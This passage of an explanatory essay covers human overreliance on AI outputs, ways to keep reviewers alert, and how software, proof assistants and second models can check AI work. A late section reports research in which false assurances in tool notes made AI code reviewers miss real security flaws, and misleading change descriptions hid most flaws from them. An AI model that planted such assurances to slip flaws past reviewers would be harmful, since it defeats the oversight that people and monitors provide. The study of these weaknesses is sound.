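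People also dislike the effort. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A firm that chooses the software version its staff prefer may well pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

Newer studies are less encouraging. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, 46 physicians wrote down their own answers before seeing the model's, but they still gave up most of their right answers when the model gave a wrong one that seemed to have a source. Answering first gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but they may not trust their own.

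In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) used tasks closer to office work, such as analysing product reviews. They had 214 people review five drafts by GPT-4o, three of which contained planted errors. Each draft came with the AI's plan for the task. Before judging the draft, some participants had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

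The group that looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors, but it did measurably better only than the "what if" group, not the group that got no questions. The paper's abstract presents the results more favorably. In a further analysis that adjusts for differences between participants, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group without questions. That analysis also reverses which tasks people did well on, so the researchers may have coded its outcome backwards. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although these did not measurably reduce overreliance.

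### Explanations and sources

Explanations may not help people spot an AI's bad reasoning, because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether explanations help, using 308 people and hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The answers came from the leading chatbots of mid-2024.

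| What came with the AI's answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

(People agreed more with wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether or not it was right. Only adding links clearly helped in both cases. Explanations did less harm when they contradicted themselves. The wrong answer about Brazil, for instance, gave its population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones.

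The links helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the AI was wrong, participants who clicked got 37% right, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click, and they took about twice as long. Clicking may not have caused the whole difference, since careful people click more. The links were also unusually good. The researchers found that all of them were real and relevant, whereas physicians in the dermatology study judged that only 61% of the displayed sources supported the model's answer.

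*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a good account of when explanations help. Across five experiments, 731 people had to find the right exit from a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. Some people also saw the path to that exit highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path ran through a wall.

Highlighting the AI's suggested path made people less likely to accept a wrong exit from a large maze, where finding the way unaided is slow. It made no difference in a small maze, which people could solve almost as quickly as they could check the path. Written directions ("left, up, right") didn't help because they were tedious to follow. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. An explanation is therefore useful if it makes checking much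 easier than doing the work. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned 50 cents for each correct one instead of one cent.

Mistakes were easier to catch in the maze experiments than they are with a language model, because the simulated AI always revealed its mistake. A language model's explanation of why a case supports a claim may leave out the sentence that shows it doesn't. The closest equivalent to the highlighted path in the maze is for software to copy the exact passage from the judgment and display it next to the claim. A link to a ninety-page judgment hardly makes checking any easier. The reader should also see the surrounding page, in case the judge is only summarising one side's argument.

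### Warnings and displayed uncertainty

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways to make people more careful with advice from GPT-4o. The 400 participants answered logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar. They first answered alone, then saw ordinary advice, advice with a warning to verify it, advice with the model's uncertain words highlighted, or guidance that left them to work out the recommended answer.

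The warning, the highlighting and leaving out the answer all reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people more likely to reject any advice, good or bad. Only the warning helped people tell good advice from bad, and only on the logic questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and made people think less of the advice. Leaving out the answer led people to trust their own judgment more, but they took significantly longer.

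Highlighting the words to which a model gave a low probability can mark harmless word choices and leave errors unmarked. A model may give "ended" a low probability because "terminated" would also fit, yet give a false date a high probability. A reader who checks only the highlighted words will then miss the false date.

### Confidence and understanding

A tool could also ask readers to judge their own understanding, but simply asking how confident they are is a poor way to do this. In some parts of the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than after they chose correctly. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites a study by Eleftheriou and colleagues in which fluent AI help left people feeling strongly that they understood, though they learned the least.

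A harder question would probably work better. For example, a partner could ask a junior to close the memo and explain which fact would change the conclusion if it were different. This is only an educated guess, but the question takes two minutes. There is better evidence for telling people afterwards whether they were right. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, participants learned to distrust a bad model only when they received the correct answers.

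### What a workplace can do

Nearly all of these experiments lasted an hour or less, and the newer ones used GPT-4o or Llama-4 Scout rather than the leading models of late 2026. They can't show what happens when someone answers the same forcing question hundreds of times, though people would very likely start to click through it. Firms can limit the extra steps to work where an error would be serious, as financial supervisors already recommend, so that people encounter them less often.

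Planting errors is a more direct way to test whether reviewers are paying attention. The idea comes from airport security, where software adds images of guns and knives to X-rays of real bags and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. Yin and colleagues proved that planted errors can also solve the problem of paying people to check a very accurate AI, but there is much less evidence on whether they keep office reviewers alert for months.

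Planted errors also help estimate how many real ones reviewers miss. Suppose a manager plants 20 errors in a month's memos, and reviewers catch 14 of them along with 7 real ones. If they also caught 70% of the real errors, there were about 10, and they missed about 3. With only 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, so they could have missed anywhere from one to eight. The estimate also requires planted errors that are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the manager plants only made-up court cases, the results won't show how well reviewers catch omissions. Someone must also keep a list of the planted errors and remove them all before the memos go out.

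Random audits, a method from accounting and factory inspection, avoid that danger. A second person rechecks a random sample of approved memos without seeing the first reviewer's notes. This gives a better estimate of how often errors occur than planting errors does, though small samples often miss rare ones. Planted errors are more useful for measuring how well reviewers spot errors.

One remedy is to work regularly without AI, much as aviation regulators have encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when it is safe. Pilots lost more of their ability to diagnose problems than of their manual skill, so the practice should include research and judgment, not just drafting. No trial seems to have shown how much practice a lawyer or analyst needs, but writing one memo in ten without AI might be a reasonable start. The firm can then run the same question through the AI and compare its answer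 with the memo, which also shows what the AI tends to leave out.

Records of who checked what can stop each reviewer from assuming that someone else did it. Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval when staff override an algorithm, a practice that Green says researchers still need to evaluate. It could easily discourage justified overrides, since people in the greenhouse gas experiment objected less often when objecting meant extra work. It would be better to require at least as much writing to approve an output as to override one. The record should also include something the reviewer can get only by opening the source, such as the sentence that supports the claim, because a ticked box doesn't show that anyone checked.

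### Reviewing one memo

The memo on ending a supply contract early, which cites nine cases, shows how these measures could work together. The review begins before anyone opens the memo, because omissions are the hardest errors to catch and reading the memo makes them harder to notice. The times are rough guesses.

1. **Write down what a good answer would contain (20 minutes).** A lawyer who knows contract law reads the contract and lists the issues, the statutes likely to matter and a provisional answer. A trainee can do the same separately and compare lists afterwards.
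2. **Look up all nine cases (15 minutes).** The trainee searches for each one in a legal database, not with the AI that wrote the memo. If one doesn't exist, the others become more suspect too, and the lawyer should consider starting again.
3. **Read what the cases decided (105 minutes).** The lawyer spends 20 minutes on each of the four cases that the conclusion depends on, and five minutes on the cited page of each of the others. The lawyer copies the supporting sentence next to each claim. A claim with no such sentence comes out.
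4. **Redo the reasoning from the contract (15 minutes).** Suppose the contract requires 90 days' notice, counted from receipt, and the supplier received a letter dated 1 March on 5 March. The notice period ends on 3 June. If the memo says 30 May, it counted from the date of the letter.
5. **Look for what is missing (30 minutes).** The lawyer compares the memo with the list from the first step, then checks whether a later statute or judgment has changed any rule it relies on.
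6. **Record the checks and decide (5 minutes).** The record names who checked each claim and against what. The lawyer can send the memo, correct it or throw it away.

This takes a little over three hours. The AI still saves a good deal of work if the memo would take eight hours by hand, but if it would take four, the saving is small and the firm might prefer to have the trainee write it.

A firm with only an hour should shorten the memo rather than skip checks. It can send the client an answer based on two cases that someone has read and leave out the other seven. If nobody at the firm knows enough contract law to do the third, fourth and fifth steps, the firm needs to find a lawyer who does before sending anything.

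## Can machines do the checking instead?

A firm with nobody who can check a memo may one day be able to buy software to do it. Many adults have forgotten how to do long division, and it hardly matters, because calculators are faster and almost never wrong. If software becomes better than people at checking citations, proofs and valuations, losing the human skill might matter just as little. This is probably the best objection to the worry about lost expertise, and people's poor record as checkers supports it.

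The comparison with calculators also suggests where the objection might fail. A calculator divides 4,182 by 17 to get 246. If the user types 41,820 by mistake, it correctly gives 2,460, and only someone with a rough idea of the answer will notice the mistake. A machine can replace a human checker when it has something to compare the output with, but for some types of error there is nothing to compare it with.

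### Does the source exist?

Checking that a source exists is the easiest job to automate, because a database search can usually settle it. The program that Xu and colleagues built for their audit splits each reference into title, authors, year and venue. It looks for the title among references it has already checked, then in a computer science database and Google Scholar, and then on the open web. If it finds nothing, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first split was wrong, and the program repeats the search. The program accepts the reference if the cited title is more than 90% the same, character by character, as the closest title it found, so an 80-character title can be off by up to seven characters.

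The program flagged 2,530 of 2.2 million references, and people confirmed that 739 of the flagged references were invalid. They did not have to look at the other 99.9% of the references, though seven in ten flags were false alarms.

Other tools raise far more false alarms. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tried five of these tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 33 with a problem, such as a wrong title, mismatched authors or a dead link.

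| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

RefChecker missed only one problem but flagged half of the good references. At those rates, if one of a paper's 40 references is false, RefChecker will probably flag it along with about 20 real ones, and someone will have to look up all 21. HalRef flagged good references about as often as bad ones (75% and 73%), so its flags didn't help users tell them apart. This may be because its developer designed it for papers in the format of certain language technology conferences.

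Badalova and Mayr blame gaps in the databases and mistakes in extracting references from PDF files, among other things. Engineers can fix much of this. The ranking could also change with other documents, since 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Automated checks don't have to be perfect to beat most peer reviewers. People wouldn't need to be trained for this job if the false alarms fell to the level that Xu and colleagues achieved.

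### Does the source support the claim?

All of this software would accept a citation to a real book that doesn't support the claim, one of the faults Rudge noticed in Deloitte's report. To catch that, a program needs the full text, which may be behind a paywall. It then has to find the relevant passage and judge whether the passage supports the claim.

The hardest part of checking a citation is judging whether the source supports the claim. Suppose a report states that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a trial that found this only in men over 60. The trial supports the claim well enough for a report about elderly men, but not for one about pregnant women. A program can't look up this judgment in a database. A language model can often make it correctly, but it may also misread the trial in the same way as the model that wrote the report.

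Plain software can at least check whether a quotation appears word for word in the source. A text search would have caught the invented quotations that two AI tools missed in the patent lawyer's filing.

### How a computer checks a proof

The best evidence that machines can do the checking comes from mathematics. A proof assistant is a program that checks whether every step of a proof follows from axioms, definitions and previously checked theorems. Lean is mathematicians' favourite proof assistant, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026).

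Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They write the numbers as 2m and 2n, and must supply a whole number k such that 2m + 2n = 2k. If they supply m + n, along with the rule that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), Lean confirms that the rule applies and accepts the proof. If they supply m × n, Lean rejects the proof because no rule justifies the step. Lean applies the same check whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, and however persuasive it sounds.

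Translating a long proof into Lean used to take experts years. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* announced that Claude had written a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles's original 1995 proof was 129 pages long and took mathematicians months to verify. Taylor offers instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use to verify their own papers.

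Proofs that no computer has checked are still sometimes wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error in one had broken a construction that the other two used, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes. About 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but these three did not, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

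This is weaker evidence for Lean than it looks. All three withdrawals came from a single error, and since 55% of the manuscripts had no code, that error was more likely than not to fall among them by chance alone. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects a step with the wrong sign.

### Whether the formal statement means what it should

Lean checks a proof against a statement written in code, so someone still has to check that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. The Lean version is false because it uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

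Anyone who tried to prove the statement would notice this mistake, but other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. A university lecture, *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, gives a supposed proof that primes are odd. Its code covers only primes equal to 4. No such primes exist, so the statement has no counterexamples and Lean accepts the proof.

Lean code may also prove less than the paper it comes with. Xena found that for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed Lean had checked the main result.

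Checking the statement can take a lot of work. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of code define the terms in the statement, and according to Xena, nobody was known to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a missing group would make the theorem false. But if a definition were too loose, the theorem could be true as stated even though the definition was wrong.

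In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about AI in mathematics but warn that a badly run rush to formalise everything would probably do "lasting damage". Unchecked definitions seem one likely cause, because later proofs would build on them.

Even so, proof assistants greatly reduce what people have to check. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the statement of the theorem takes only a line or two of code. Someone who understands those lines doesn't have to read the rest, but they do have to run the check, which can be difficult. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London ran out of memory on his own computer and completed the check only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

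### Proving that software won't crash

Programmers often test software by fuzzing, or feeding it huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. An input they haven't tried might still crash it. A proof can cover every input, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such proofs historically took years of expert work.

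Anthropic and the company Theorem had Claude turn existing fuzzing tests for 123 open-source libraries into formal statements and prove them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 ways of calling the libraries, for any input under 64 megabytes. A Russian report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), gives their length as about 180 million lines. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and no team of human reviewers could have done all this in the same time.

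The proofs don't cover programs that do several things at once, or faults in the hardware. For researchers and analysts, a bigger limit is that a program can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. A proof that a program won't crash would not catch the script that treats −99 as a real income. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, where the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect.

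A machine can check whether work follows a rule once someone has written the rule down. For example, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published specification. But few valuation spreadsheets have a specification, and writing one requires much of the knowledge needed to check the spreadsheet by hand.

The guarantee a proof gives also depends on the software that runs the program. The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that had been proved correct in Lean. The fuzzing revealed a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof didn't cover. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification and assumptions. Their firm sells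 help with those choices, but the examples from mathematics support their argument. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about such proofs, but isn't much more confident in a system when told it is "formally verified", because people mean such different things by the term.

### Contracts, valuations and research plans

Much professional work doesn't produce a statement that can be proved. Software can check that a contract defines every term it uses and that every cross-reference leads to a real clause. It can't look up whether a court in some future dispute would consider 30 days "reasonable notice", or whether the client would rather have a cheap way out of the contract or a supplier that can't leave.

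Similarly, a program can catch a formula in a valuation that leaves out a row, but nobody can look up whether sales will grow 3% or 6% a year, and that difference can double the value of a company. In research, software can calculate how many patients a trial needs to detect a given effect, but it can't determine whether the trial measures something that matters to patients.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models' judgment on such questions by giving them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels on about 55 pairs (60%), only nine more than random guessing would average. The estimated figure for people was 77%. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 with three newer models. Two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

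With only 92 pairs, a few lucky or unlucky choices can move a score by several points, so the rerun doesn't show that models are getting worse. The labels are also the experts' opinions, so the test would sometimes mark a model wrong for having better judgment than they do. But the models that prove famous theorems did no better on this test than older ones, so we can't assume that skill at checkable work carries over to judgment.

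### One model checking another

When there is no mechanical test, a firm may use a second model to review the first one's work. Suppose 90% of the first model's memos are right and the reviewing model approves 95% of those. If it approves 90% of the wrong ones, its approval raises the chance that a memo is right only from 90% to 90.5%. If it approves 20% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to about 98%.

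The second model can miss most of the first one's errors, even if it does well on the memos it would have got right itself, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. The second model helps most when it has something the first lacked, such as the full text of a judgment, the result of running the code, or a different method. Liu and Gao cite research finding that models generally fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and may make it worse.

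Outside information can mislead a model too. In October 2026, Liu and Gao published a study of models that look for security flaws in code using notes from an analysis tool. They ran 16,572 audits with eleven model set-ups from four companies, using 916 pairs of functions, each with a flawed and a repaired version. Some of the notes gave false assurances, for example that the code checks the length of an input before copying it, when it doesn't. Others raised false alarms, for example that this check is missing from the repaired version.

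Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances reduced the models' detection rate for real flaws by up to 19 percentage points. False alarms never measurably reduced accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check reported missing and find it. True notes barely helped. Much like people who make errors of omission, the models checked less carefully when a tool reported no problem. Anyone who wants to hide a flaw could exploit this. Liu and Gao cite an experiment in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real flaws from AI reviewers.

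Telling the models to treat assurances as claims to verify seemed to help at first, but the benefit disappeared on new data. Making verification a separate step worked better. The model first checked each note against the code, then did the audit with a list of the notes that had failed. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points. A second model's gain was about half as large and could be due to chance. The functions were short and the models saw each one in isolation, so the numbers might be quite different for a whole program or a legal memo.

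### Which human skills are still worth keeping?

People who want to preserve human checking skill usually argue that an automatic check may work for years and then stop, as the accountants' tax program did when their managers replaced it, and that someone then has to understand the work. They also point to accountability, since a court can fine a lawyer or suspend an auditor but can't do either to a language model. A signature also means little if the signer couldn't have known that the document was wrong.

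Opponents can reply that maintaining a skill across a whole staff is expensive. If 200 lawyers each spend two hours a week practising without AI, the firm gives up the work of about ten full-time staff. The same money might pay for much better checking software, which would also protect clients when the lawyers are tired. Accountability also doesn't require everyone who signs to be able to redo the work, since company directors answer for accounts that they couldn't audit themselves.

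But the directors can do this only because auditors exist, so some people need the skill even if most don't. How many depends on the task. There is little reason to keep training people to look up references or check the algebra in a formal proof once software does it better, but much more reason to keep people who can tell whether a formal statement means what it should, or whether a growth forecast is plausible. Better software may eventually do that too, but a firm that stops training people before then takes a big risk, because training replacements could take years.

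For some tasks, a firm can test when it is safe to stop having people check AI outputs. It can plant false references in a set of memos and see whether the software or the trainees miss more of them. This test doesn't work for growth forecasts, because nobody will know which ones were wrong until years later.
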